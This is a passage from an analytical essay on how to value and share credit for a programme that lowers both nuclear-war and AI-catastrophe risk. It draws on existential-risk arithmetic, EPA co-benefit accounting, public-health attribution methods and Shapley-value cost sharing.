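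That calculation assumes that nothing else will end humanity in the next million years. Thorstad included the other risks. If the total risk is 20% a century, the expected future is about four centuries instead of 10,000, and the cost rises to $50 per year of life. He then dropped the assumption that spending today lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250 per year of life.

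He estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. With the same assumptions about biology, the biosecurity spending has gone from 800 times better than those programmes to two and a half times worse.

The invented channel would still look cost-effective under the same calculation. With 10 billion people alive, 12 days of civilisation is more than 300 million years of life, so at $10 million each year of life costs about 3 cents. But the low cost is weak evidence about real crisis channels, because the programme's effect on the chance of a crisis is made up. That effect would have to be more than 3,000 times smaller before the cost reached $100 per year of life. A funder who gets a cost this low from real inputs should check the assumed effect carefully.

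Thorstad's other complaint is about the period a probability covers. Nick Bostrom has argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, assuming 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth over the next billion years. The arithmetic works only if the reduction applies to the total risk over that whole billion years. Humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. A programme that makes the next few decades safer cannot achieve that.

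### If the danger passes

The best reply is that risk won't stay high. Humanity may be in a *time of perils*, a short, dangerous period when it has powerful weapons and technologies but hasn't yet learned to control them. If it gets through, risk may fall to a very low level and stay there. Preventing a catastrophe now would then save a long future instead of a few more dangerous centuries.

Thorstad accepts that this could rescue the case for reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if each dangerous century has a 20% risk.

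| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

(His text attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives it for 0.01%, as the table does.)

He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

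The table starts at two centuries, but many people who worry about AI expect the dangerous period to end sooner. If it ends within this century, Thorstad's formula simplifies to:

**value of the cut = *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ later risk**

Now a higher *r* makes the same proportional cut more valuable, as common sense suggests. If the later risk is 0.1%, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries, and cutting a 2% risk by a tenth is worth two. So the paradox depends on the danger continuing after this century.

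Why would it stop? Thorstad examines three reasons and finds all of them weak.

- **Humanity becomes wiser.** Ord hopes that civilisation will grow more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population. Merging them into a single actor would multiply the number of people each is responsible for by at most 20, so it couldn't make safety more than 20 times as important to them. Pessimists need risk to fall by far more than that.

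- **Humanity becomes richer.** Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled a society that values extra consumption less as it grows wealthier and spends more on safety, until risk falls towards zero. In his model consumption drives the risk. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, and the model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, which they rarely do for a benefit that every country shares.

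- **Humanity settles other planets.** This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting a single authority in charge of managing all the other risks. For a programme that claims to reduce AI risk, this reason matters most, but it is awkward to rely on because a single authority with that much power is close to what many people mean by an AI catastrophe. A funder who values the channel by the very long future it protects should say which of these reasons they believe, because the estimate may depend more on that choice than on anything about crises.

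If a funder counts only people alive now, the next century's risks hardly change the value of protecting those people, because almost all of them will be dead before those risks arrive.

### Catastrophes that people survive

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, reach the opposite result, that other dangers make it more valuable to avert a given catastrophe. In their economic model, a catastrophe permanently reduces people's consumption but leaves them alive to face the next one. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by *willingness to pay*, the largest share of its consumption that a society would permanently give up to avert it.

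Their simplest example has two dates, today and a later one, and consumption would be 1 at both if nothing went wrong. Two catastrophes are certain to strike by the later date, and each halves consumption. Welfare at each date is −1 ÷ consumption, so it falls faster the poorer people get.

1. **Doing nothing.** Later consumption is a quarter. Total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

2. **Averting one of the two.** Later consumption is a half, so welfare is −3 before anyone pays. Paying a share *w* of consumption at both dates makes it −3 ÷ (1 − *w*). This equals −5, the result of doing nothing, when *w* is 40%. Society would pay up to 40%.

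3. **Averting the only catastrophe.** If the second had never existed, doing nothing would give −3 and averting the first would give −2 ÷ (1 − *w*). Society would pay only 33%.

4. **Averting both.** Welfare is −2 ÷ (1 − *w*), which equals −5 when *w* is 60%.

The second catastrophe therefore raises the value of averting the first from 33% to 40%. Halving consumption from 1 to a half lowers welfare by one unit, whereas halving it again, to a quarter, lowers welfare by two units, even though the second drop in consumption is smaller.

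The values also can't be added together. Averting both catastrophes is worth 60% of everything a country's citizens consume, but a government that commissioned a separate study of each would receive two answers of 40% and might conclude that averting both was worth 80%.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35%. Each passes its own cost-benefit test, because 40% is more than 35%. But the results are:

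| Choice | Welfare after paying |
|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5 |
| Avert one | −4.62 |
| Avert both | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing but worse than averting just one. Averting either is worth 40% only while the other is still coming. Once society has averted the first, averting the second is worth 33%, which is less than it costs.

All this depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of *relative risk aversion*, which is 2 in the example. Background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe if the coefficient is above 1 and lowers it if the coefficient is below 1. At exactly 1, halving consumption does the same harm at any level of wealth, so society would pay 29% to avert either catastrophe whether or not the other existed, and the ordinary cost-benefit test works. Martin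 and Pindyck say that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts the coefficient between 2 and 5, but they regard it as a choice for policymakers.

It can also be wrong to begin with the best single project. In another of their examples, society would pay 50% to avert one catastrophe at a cost of 33%, and 37.5% to avert either of two others at a cost of 20% each. If it could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan is to avert the other two and leave the first alone. In general, the analyst has to compare every combination.

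They tried this with rough figures for seven real dangers, each of which would cost between 1% and 4% of consumption to avert. With risk aversion of 2, society should avert five of them, including nuclear terrorism and a major pandemic, but not a climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. They call several of the inputs speculative, so the example is more useful for showing how the choice depends on risk aversion than for deciding whether to avert any particular danger.

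### Which effect applies to nuclear war and AI

The running example has one catastrophe of each kind. An AI catastrophe destroys nearly everything, so as a background danger it lowers the value of preventing a nuclear war. Martin and Pindyck's calculation doesn't work for an AI catastrophe, because with no consumption left, −1 ÷ consumption is minus infinity, and no finite cost to prevent it would be too high.

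The economists' argument makes sense for most nuclear wars, because most would leave survivors. A country already ruined by a pandemic or climate change would suffer terribly if it lost half of what remained. The risk of such catastrophes could therefore make preventing a nuclear war more valuable, provided the analyst is measuring the survivors' welfare.

The basis points in the running example treat every hundredth of the future's value as equally important, so a nuclear war that destroys a tenth of what is left does less damage if something else has already destroyed half. An analyst who thinks survivors of several disasters would be much worse off than this implies should change the fraction of value lost when the disasters occur together. Raising the finished estimate because "background risk increases willingness to pay" would mix two scales, since basis points don't measure willingness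 to pay.

### One policy that averts two kinds of catastrophe

Martin and Pindyck also give a simple way to value one policy that reduces two risks, and it works whether background risk raises or lowers the policy's value. Each type of catastrophe has an *arrival rate*, the average number of events a year. If a policy would prevent some events of both types, they combine the preventable events into a single stream and treat the policy as averting that whole stream.

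They roughly estimate that nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism each have an arrival rate of 4% a year. Suppose that inspecting shipping containers would stop half of the nuclear attacks and a quarter of the biological ones.

1. Split the nuclear attacks into those the inspections would stop, at 2% a year, and those they would miss, also at 2%.
2. Split the biological attacks in the same way, into 1% and 3%.
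3. Merge the preventable attacks into one stream of 3% a year. Two thirds of its events are nuclear and one third are biological, and the average damage reflects that mixture.
4. Work out what society would pay to end that stream, and compare it with the cost of the inspections.

The background risk still includes the attacks that the inspections would miss. The policy has one benefit and one cost, and each prevented attack is counted once.

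For the channel, the stream would contain the nuclear wars and AI catastrophes it prevents. A nuclear war that an AI system triggered would be a single event in the stream, so the analyst has to remove duplicates before adding the two arrival rates.

Martin and Pindyck assume that different catastrophes arrive independently, but in the running example a severe crisis raises the chance of both a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe. Their model can handle this if the crisis is the event that arrives, because it allows the damage from an event to be random. A crisis can then lead to either catastrophe, both, or (most often) neither. The channel averts a small share of crises, as in the shorter calculation that gave 0.67 basis points.

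### What changes for a single grant

A $10 million programme costs less than a ten-millionth of the world's annual output. Paying for it doesn't make anybody noticeably poorer, so the reason for averting only one of two catastrophes no longer applies. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary test of whether the benefit exceeds the cost is good enough for small projects, as long as there aren't too many of them.

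Society can avert a very large number of catastrophes, by a foundation's standards, before the next one is no longer worth averting. In their example of small catastrophes, averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. With risk aversion of 2, society should stop after averting 17, having given up more than a fifth of its consumption.

The programme also changes total risk too little to matter much for the value of other work. It prevents less than one basis point of loss, so it makes every other project that protects the future more valuable by less than one part in ten thousand. By contrast, a treaty that cut the chance of AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% would make preventing an independent nuclear war about 6% more valuable, because more of the futures saved from war would also escape the AI catastrophe. Governments planning something on that scale should value their nuclear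 and AI policies together.

The level of background risk affects the value of small grants that protect the same long future in a similar way, so someone choosing between the channel and another such programme can mostly ignore it. It does matter when comparing the channel with malaria nets, and that comparison should be done with both a high and a low later risk.

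## Apply the accounting rules of air-quality regulation and public health

Air-pollution regulators have argued for decades about whether a rule should get credit for benefits it was not written to produce. Public-health researchers face a related problem, because one death can have several causes and several programmes may claim to have prevented it. Both fields have worked out accounting rules that also apply to a dual-benefit measure.

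### The mercury rule

Coal-fired power plants emit mercury, which builds up in fish and can harm the developing brains of children whose mothers eat the fish. In 2012, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule limiting mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. It expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year, and it valued the mercury reductions at only $4 million to $6 million a year.

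But the equipment that removes toxic metals also cuts fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. With that co-benefit included, EPA estimated the total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion a year. The Supreme Court repeated all these figures in *Michigan v. EPA* in 2015. Mercury reductions accounted for less than one dollar in every 6,000 of the counted benefits.

The mercury figure was so small partly because it left out most of mercury's harms. It covered only lost IQ among children in families that ate freshwater fish they had caught themselves. EPA had no dollar value for effects on adults' hearts or on wildlife. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, point out that methods for valuing harm from fine particles were well established, while those for mercury had been developed only recently. A co-benefit can therefore dominate a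 total because it is larger or because it is easier to measure.

In the channel programme, the co-benefit makes up most of the total of 0.67 basis points, even though it is the harder part to measure. An analyst should write next to each part how they obtained it, since readers can't tell from the total alone.

### How EPA treats co-benefits in 2026

The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate the plants. Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* explains that the Court did not decide whether co-benefits count. EPA's position on this has since changed with the administration.

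| Date | What EPA did | Fine-particle benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Withdrew its finding that regulating the plants' toxic emissions was justified, but kept the limits | Gave them no weight in the finding |
| 2023–2024 | Restored the finding, then tightened the limits | Counted them |
| January 2026 | Issued a rule on gas turbines | Stopped giving them a dollar value |
| February 2026 | Repealed the 2024 tightening and returned to the 2012 limits | Gave no dollar value and no number of deaths or illnesses |

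The 2026 change goes further than the one in 2020, when EPA argued that fine particles were not the mercury rule's target. EPA now gives no dollar value to cuts in fine particles or ozone in any air rule, because it considers the estimates too uncertain. Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* quotes the agency's complaint that past figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". EPA told Axios that it would resume assigning dollar values once its models met "rigorous" standards (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

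The old estimates are uncertain. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) lists assumptions behind them, including that deaths remain proportional to particle concentration even below the legal limit, and that every kind of fine particle is equally deadly. Estimates from the leading studies sometimes differ by a factor of two or more. But a scientific advisory board that reviewed the methods in 2024 recommended combining the studies into a single estimate with a range around it. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under Biden, also told Hirji that the agency could publish a range, as it had before.

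In EPA's February analysis, the reported net benefit of the repeal is only the money that power companies save, about $670 million over ten years, with nothing subtracted for harm to health. The agency's spokespeople say that declining to put a price on a health effect is different from ignoring it. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, objects in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that assuming no harm doesn't mean there is none.

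EPA may not even have needed the omission. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, sets the two analyses side by side. In 2024 EPA expected the tighter limits to cost $790 million and to bring $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. The costs were twice the priced benefits with every co-benefit included, so the case for the tighter limits depended on effects that EPA had not priced, such as less mercury in fish. On those figures, EPA could have counted the lost health and climate benefits and still reported a saving from the repeal. (The comparison is rough, because the two analyses use different forecasts and dollars of different years.)

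Environmental groups and a coalition of states have challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court, where there had been no significant argument on the merits by June 2026.

A funder valuing the channel would do better to report that the benefit runs from 0.08 to 0.67 basis points, depending on the AI link, and to give the reasons for each end of the range. Like EPA, the funder may be tempted to leave the effect on AI risk blank, because it is very uncertain and a blank may seem more honest. But a blank counts as zero in the total, and the programme's estimated cost is then $125 million per basis point instead of $15 million.

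### The case for counting every effect

Aldy and colleagues examined 48 major air-quality rules from 1997 to 2019 for which EPA had put a dollar value on at least some of the benefits. On average, co-benefits made up 46% of the total dollar value, and nearly all of them came from reducing fine particles. Half of the rules would have failed a cost-benefit test if EPA had counted only the benefits of reducing the pollutant each rule targeted.

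Economists don't see that as a reason to distrust the rules. Calling an effect a "co-benefit" means only that the regulator was aiming at something else. Cost-benefit analysis compares how well off people are with and without a policy, so an avoided heart attack counts as a benefit whichever pollutant the law names.

The choice between labeling a benefit a target or a co-benefit can also be arbitrary. Aldy and colleagues treat fuel savings as a main purpose of three joint rules on vehicle emissions and fuel economy because one of the two agencies that wrote them is responsible for fuel economy. If they had classified the savings by EPA's responsibilities alone, about $130 billion in target benefits would have become co-benefits, even though drivers would have paid the same amount for fuel.

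The same argument requires an analyst to count unintended harms. For example, a limit on overfishing increased air pollution from the plants that process the catch. EPA has not always treated unintended effects consistently. In 2020 it gave no weight to fine particles in its mercury finding, but its analysis of a vehicle rule that year included changes in traffic deaths and congestion, which the rule did not target.

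The AI benefit, if real, counts in full even though the channel's designers had military crises in mind. Any harm also counts in full, such as leaders taking more risks because they expect to talk their way out of a crisis.

Co-benefits may also be so large in Aldy and colleagues' data because measuring another category of benefit takes time and money, and an agency has little reason to continue once the benefits it has priced exceed the costs. The benefits of reducing fine particles are usually enough to exceed them. Grant-makers have a similar incentive to stop looking once a proposal has passed, so the effects they count may be those that were convenient to measure.

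### Would a direct measure do better?

Critics of the mercury rule said that if fine particles cause most of the harm, EPA should regulate fine particles directly. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued in 2012 that this would cost less than reducing them through a rule on toxic pollutants.

Aldy and colleagues agree that a direct rule could cut fine particles by the same amount for less money. But it would save money by removing less mercury. To prefer the direct rule, the critic has to show that the saving is worth more than the lost mercury reduction, which requires counting both effects of both rules. The objection therefore can't justify leaving out co-benefits.

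It also assumes that somebody will adopt the direct rule. In May 2020 EPA set aside the fine-particle benefits of the mercury rule, and about three weeks earlier it had proposed not to tighten the national standard for fine particles.

Dudley's point is still a good reason to look for alternatives, because a rule can pass a cost-benefit test and be much worse than another rule that nobody considered. Suppose a project aimed directly at AI could provide the channel's whole AI benefit, 0.60 basis points. The channel delivers 0.67 basis points for $10 million, so the direct project would be the better purchase if it cost less than about $9 million. At $9.5 million it would provide the AI benefit for less money than the channel does, but it would still be slightly worse value because it lacks the nuclear benefit. If the direct project also made an AI-triggered nuclear war less likely, a funder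 would have to add that benefit before comparing the two.

### Benefits that another rule already requires

The critics also accuse EPA of double counting. C. Boyden Gray, a lawyer and former White House counsel, argued in 2015 that whenever EPA credits a new rule with cutting fine particles or ozone, it counts reductions that existing standards already require.

Whether he is right depends on what the polluter does. Suppose an existing rule makes a power company remove 100 tonnes of soot a year. A new mercury rule then leads it to install equipment that could also remove 30 tonnes of soot.

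- If the company keeps its old filters running as before, it removes 130 tonnes. The extra 30 are a real co-benefit of the mercury rule.
- If it saves money by running the old filters less, it still removes 100 tonnes. The mercury rule has no soot benefit, and an analyst who credits it with 30 tonnes is counting part of the old rule's benefit again.
- If the old filters already removed enough mercury, the company changes nothing. The new rule then has no costs and no benefits.

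Economists call the second case *regulatory rebound*. It is most likely when the law caps total pollution, because one plant can then emit more when another emits less.

The solution is a shared *baseline*, a description of what would happen without the new rule. EPA's guidelines tell analysts to assume that everyone will obey every earlier rule, including rules that have not yet taken effect. Analysts credit each new rule only with what it adds to that baseline, so they can't count the first 100 tonnes under two rules.

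A baseline can also make a harm hard to find. Trump had exempted most of the affected power plants from the 2024 limits until July 2029, and EPA included those exemptions in the baseline for its repeal. The repeal therefore appears to add only 76 pounds of mercury in 2028, compared with 1,422 pounds in 2030. This accounting is correct for the repeal because the additional mercury from the exempt plants is attributable to the exemptions, but that mercury goes uncounted if nobody analyses them.

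A foundation that funds several US–China projects should write one baseline and use it for all of them. The baseline would include the AI-incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 and the defence officials' talks on crisis communications. If each applicant writes its own baseline, two applicants may both assume that no channel exists and claim the same improvement.

However, EPA's assumption of full compliance is too strong for diplomacy. Power companies face penalties for breaking federal rules, while governments often let an announced dialogue lapse. The programme would get almost no credit if Washington and Beijing were assumed certain to build a working channel without it, and too much if they were assumed certain not to. If there were an even chance that they would build an equally good channel unaided, the programme's expected benefit would be half what it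 would be if they never did.

Rebound can happen in diplomacy too. If the Pentagon cancels its own crisis exercise because the programme is paying for a similar one, the programme has added only the difference between the two.

### What US guidance requires

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version is in force. Biden's budget office replaced it in November 2023, but Trump ordered its return in January 2025, and EPA cites it as the basis for the February 2026 analysis.

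Circular A-4 defines an *ancillary benefit* as a favourable effect that is unrelated or secondary to a rule's legal purpose. A *countervailing risk* is a harmful effect on health, safety, the environment or the economy that the rule's direct costs don't already include. In the circular's example, fuel-economy standards can have the ancillary benefit of reducing refinery pollution and the countervailing risk of making vehicles less safe.

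Agencies should identify important effects of both kinds and add them to the direct benefits and costs "as appropriate". They should try to quantify and price these effects, using the same standards of evidence as for direct effects. EPA's decision not to price fine particles is hard to reconcile with that guidance, although the guidance also allows agencies to describe effects in words when they can't measure them well.

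The circular's requirement for equal standards of evidence is its most useful part for a nuclear–AI valuation. Supporters of the channel may demand detailed proof that it would encourage leaders to take risks, yet accept a plausible story about how it would reduce AI risk. Sceptics may do the opposite. Under the circular's rule, the analyst would ask of each claim who would act differently, how often, and on what evidence.

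### Health benefits of climate policy

Burning less coal reduces both carbon dioxide and soot, so climate economists have studied co-benefits extensively. Karlsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 239 studies on the co-benefits of climate policies. Aldy and colleagues report that most of these studies dealt with air pollution and that the co-benefits alone were often worth more than the policies cost. Other studies in the review covered biodiversity, water quality and energy security.

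The standard estimate of a policy's health benefit takes four steps. Analysts calculate how much the policy would reduce pollution, model how that would change the air people breathe, use medical studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and multiply each number by a dollar value per case.

Double counting can occur at several of these steps. The fall in pollution may include cuts that clean-air laws already require. Where a cap fixes total emissions, a climate policy may leave the air no cleaner but make the cap cheaper to meet. The benefit is then the money saved, and adding a health benefit for the same tonnes would count them twice. Items on the list of illnesses can also overlap. EPA's list for fine particles includes both hospital admissions and cardiac arrests, so EPA excludes the first hospital visit from the cost of a cardiac arrest to avoid counting that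 visit twice.

Benefits can be added when they reach people by separate routes. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November 2026 that repealing US standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, on top of the lost climate benefits. These can be added because air pollution and climate change harm people in different ways, even when the emissions come from the same source.

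The channel's two benefits pass that test in the running example because nuclear war and AI catastrophe are separate events with separate losses. "Greater strategic stability" would not pass as a third benefit, because it matters here only as a cause of the other two. Only its other effects, such as fewer deaths in small naval clashes, would deserve a separate entry.

### Why causes can add up to more than 100%

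In public health, the *attributable share* of a cause is the fraction of deaths that would not have happened without it. Suppose 100 people die of throat cancer:

| What the cancer required | Deaths | Prevented if nobody smoked | Prevented if nobody drank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both smoking and drinking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoking only | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Drinking only | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
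| Total | 100 | 75 | 65 |

Smoking is responsible for 75% of the 100 deaths and drinking for 65%. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to 140%, because the 50 people who needed both causes to fall ill would have been saved by removing either one and so count toward both figures. Removing both causes would save 90 people, so adding the two shares overstates the benefit.

Official death statistics add up to 100% because they assign each death to one underlying cause, normally the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it. The rule for nuclear and AI scenarios instead assigns each scenario to the catastrophe that does the final damage. Either method works as long as it assigns every case to exactly one category.

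The distinction matters when an analyst collects claims from several specialists. In the running example, eliminating severe crises would prevent 240 of 440 nuclear wars, so crises have an attributable share of 55%. A specialist in warning systems might attribute 60% of nuclear wars to false alarms. Both could be right, because some wars need both a crisis and a false alarm. But the two shares add up to 115%, so a funder who supported both a crisis programme and a warning programme could not expect the full reduction from each.

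Shares of different totals can't be added. In the example, crises account for 55% of the nuclear wars and about 18% of the AI catastrophes, but the sum isn't a share of either total.

### Apply each measure to the deaths that remain

Health ministries and aid agencies use the Lives Saved Tool, a computer model developed at Johns Hopkins University, to estimate how many mothers and children a set of health measures would save. It avoids overcounting by applying each measure only to the deaths that earlier measures would not have prevented.

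Suppose 1,000 children would die of a disease, and three measures, each used alone, would prevent 50%, 40% and 30% of the deaths. Adding these shares gives 1,200 lives saved, which is impossible. If the measures are applied in turn, the first saves 500 children, the second saves 40% of the remaining 500, or 200, and the third saves 30% of the remaining 300, or 90, for a total of 790.

The total number of children saved is the same in any order, but the credit each measure gets can change. If the 50% measure comes last instead of first, it gets credit for saving 210 children instead of 500. The tool applies prevention before treatment because a child who never falls ill doesn't need treatment.

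It also allows for care that people already receive. For a measure that could affect every death from a disease:

**share of deaths prevented = effectiveness × increase in coverage ÷ (1 − effectiveness × existing coverage)**

If a vaccine is 80% effective and coverage rises from 50% to 75% of children, deaths from the disease fall by 0.8 × 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or a third. The denominator accounts for the deaths that current coverage already prevents, which is also the purpose of EPA's baseline.

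The same method works for measures against nuclear war. Crises add 240 of the 440 nuclear wars in 10,000 futures. A measure that prevented half of all severe crises would avert 120 wars, as would one that halved the additional danger within each crisis. Together they would avert 180, because the second would apply to only half as many crises.

This calculation assumes that each measure works as well on the risk left by the others as it would alone, which often overestimates their combined effect. A second hotline would probably achieve very little once the first worked well, since both would help in the same crises. The first programme might also prevent the easy crises and leave the ones that nobody knows how to stop. But if two measures depend on each other, as equipment and trained staff can, the calculation would underestimate their combined effect.

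### When saving people from one cause makes the next more worthwhile

Preventing one cause of death can increase the value of preventing another. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (1999), Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin argued that people have more reason to protect themselves against one disease when they are less likely to die of something else first. If other causes kill 40% of children, saving a child from measles leads to a long life in 60% of cases. If other causes kill only 20%, it does so in 80% of cases, and the measles vaccine is worth a third more.

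They looked for evidence in a United Nations vaccination campaign. Vaccinating pregnant women against tetanus protects their newborns from it, but there is no obvious medical reason it would make the babies heavier. They found that the campaign increased birth weights, and took this as a sign that mothers invested more in babies who were more likely to survive. The result fits the theory, though clinics that give vaccines often provide other care that could also raise birth weights.

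The effect is small for risks as low as those in the running example. There is also no evidence that governments would respond as the mothers may have. Officials who worried less about nuclear war might turn their attention to AI or relax about both.

Interaction between measures can also cause double counting. Some of the value of two measures exists only if both succeed. If each measure's analyst assumes that the other measure will work, both analysts will count that value. The analyst of a combined plan should count it once, in the total for the pair.

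### Measured effects and judged effects

Regulators and health researchers can check many of their inputs. Monitors record the particles in a city's air, and researchers can compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities over many years, as Harvard's Six Cities study did from the 1970s to the 1990s. Trials can measure how many children a vaccine protects. EPA considers a twofold disagreement between leading studies of fine particles serious enough to stop publishing a dollar figure. By contrast, in Kwong and colleagues' workshops on US–China crises, estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war in one scenario differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

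The accounting rules still apply when the inputs are guesses, because a war can be prevented only once, however likely it was. But the channel's analyst can't get the kind of evidence that air-quality regulators use. A better study might show that EPA's old estimates for fine particles were double what they should have been, whereas no trial can compare a hundred crises with a channel to a hundred without one.

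## Divide credit and cost between funders

A fund deciding whether to support a joint project needs to know its own counterfactual impact. Funds that want to report a joint result need a rule for dividing credit for it. People often use one number for both purposes, which can lead a fund to choose the wrong grant and to claim credit that another fund also claims.

Suppose a nuclear fund and an AI fund pay for a project that costs $10 million and yields 14 units of benefit. One unit is the good that either fund could do by spending $1 million elsewhere. (These figures are invented and have nothing to do with the channel programme's 0.67 basis points.)

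If the project would have collapsed had either fund withdrawn, each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 14 units, and the two claims add up to 28. If either fund would have paid for the whole project had the other withdrawn, each has a counterfactual impact of 0, and the claims add up to 0 even though the project did 14 units of good.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing a total into shares that always add up to exactly that total. It has long appealed to accountants as well as game theorists. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could use it to assign costs internally.

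Each party's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

| Case | Order of joining | Nuclear fund adds | AI fund adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project requires both | Nuclear fund first | 0 | 14 |
| | AI fund first | 14 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **7** | **7** |
| Either would suffice | Nuclear fund first | 14 | 0 |
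| | AI fund first | 0 | 14 |
| | **Average** | **7** | **7** |

For any number of parties *n*, let *v*(S) be the value that a group S can produce without the others, and let *s* be the number of parties in S. Then:

**Shapley value of party *i* = sum over every group S without *i* of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(S and *i*) − *v*(S)]**

The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly that group has joined before *i*.

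The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and a party's share of two separate projects is the sum of its shares of each. None of these conditions depends on how much each party spent. If the project requires both funds, each gets 7 units of credit even if one paid $9 million and the other $1 million.

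Most joint efforts fall between the two cases in the table. David Manheim's essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* imagines three teams that each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. At least one succeeds 87.5% of the time. But a team makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, which happens 12.5% of the time, so the three teams' counterfactual credit adds up to only 37.5% of a vaccine's value. The Shapley value gives each team about 29%, for a total of 87.5%.

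### Sharing the cost

Funds with different missions may each value only part of the result. Suppose the nuclear fund values only the fall in nuclear risk, at 6 units, and the AI fund values only the fall in AI risk, at 8. The project costs 10, so neither will pay for it alone. Together they value it at 14, which leaves a surplus of 4.

If they divide the surplus equally, each gains 2, so the nuclear fund pays 4 and the AI fund pays 6. The equal division is also the Shapley value of the surplus, because neither fund can produce any surplus alone and together they produce 4.

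Other divisions would also work, because both funds gain as long as the nuclear fund pays more than 2 and less than 6. If each fund pays 5, for example, the nuclear fund gains 1 and the AI fund gains 3. Equal division of the surplus is a reasonable starting point, but a fund isn't wrong to prefer another split within that range.

Each fund also has a reason to understate what the project is worth to it. If the AI fund claims a value of 5, the apparent surplus is only 1, and under equal division the fund pays 4.5 instead of 6. If both funds understate their values by 3, the total appears to be 8, less than the cost, and they abandon a project that would have benefited both. Young's *Cost Allocation and Demand Revelation in Public Enterprises* proposes having users bid for a shared service, which then goes to the group that yields the largest net surplus. Two foundations could probably avoid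 most of the problem by showing each other their estimates.

### How dam builders divide costs

Engineers met this problem when they built dams that generated electricity, controlled floods and made rivers navigable. A common solution is the *separable-costs–remaining-benefits* method:

1. For each purpose, find the *separable cost*, which is how much cheaper the project would be without that purpose.
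2. Find the most that it would be worth spending on the purpose. This is its benefit or the cost of achieving it separately, whichever is lower.
3. Subtract the separable cost from that amount to get the *remaining benefit*.
4. Charge each purpose its separable cost, then divide the rest of the bill in proportion to the remaining benefits.

Suppose a nuclear-only or AI-only version of the funds' project would also cost 10. Dropping either purpose would save nothing, so both separable costs are zero and the remaining benefits are 6 and 8. The nuclear fund pays 10 × 6 ÷ 14, or about 4.3, and the AI fund pays about 5.7. Compared with dividing the surplus equally, this gives more of it to the fund that values the project more.

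The split changes if dropping a purpose would save money. If a nuclear-only version costs 7 and an AI-only version costs 9, the nuclear purpose adds 1 to the total cost and the AI purpose adds 3. That leaves a joint cost of 6, which the funds share equally because each has remaining benefits of 5. The nuclear fund then pays 1 + 3 = 4 and the AI fund pays 3 + 3 = 6, the same as under equal division.

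The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US federal agency, had to divide such costs. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, the 1933 law that created the agency required it to charge parts of its dams' cost to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defence and power. The division was political because the agency's electricity prices were supposed to be a yardstick for private companies, and charging more to navigation and flood control made its power look cheaper. Time's *POWER* reports that the TVA's ousted chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused his fellow director David Lilienthal of wanting to shift most of the expense to those two purposes.

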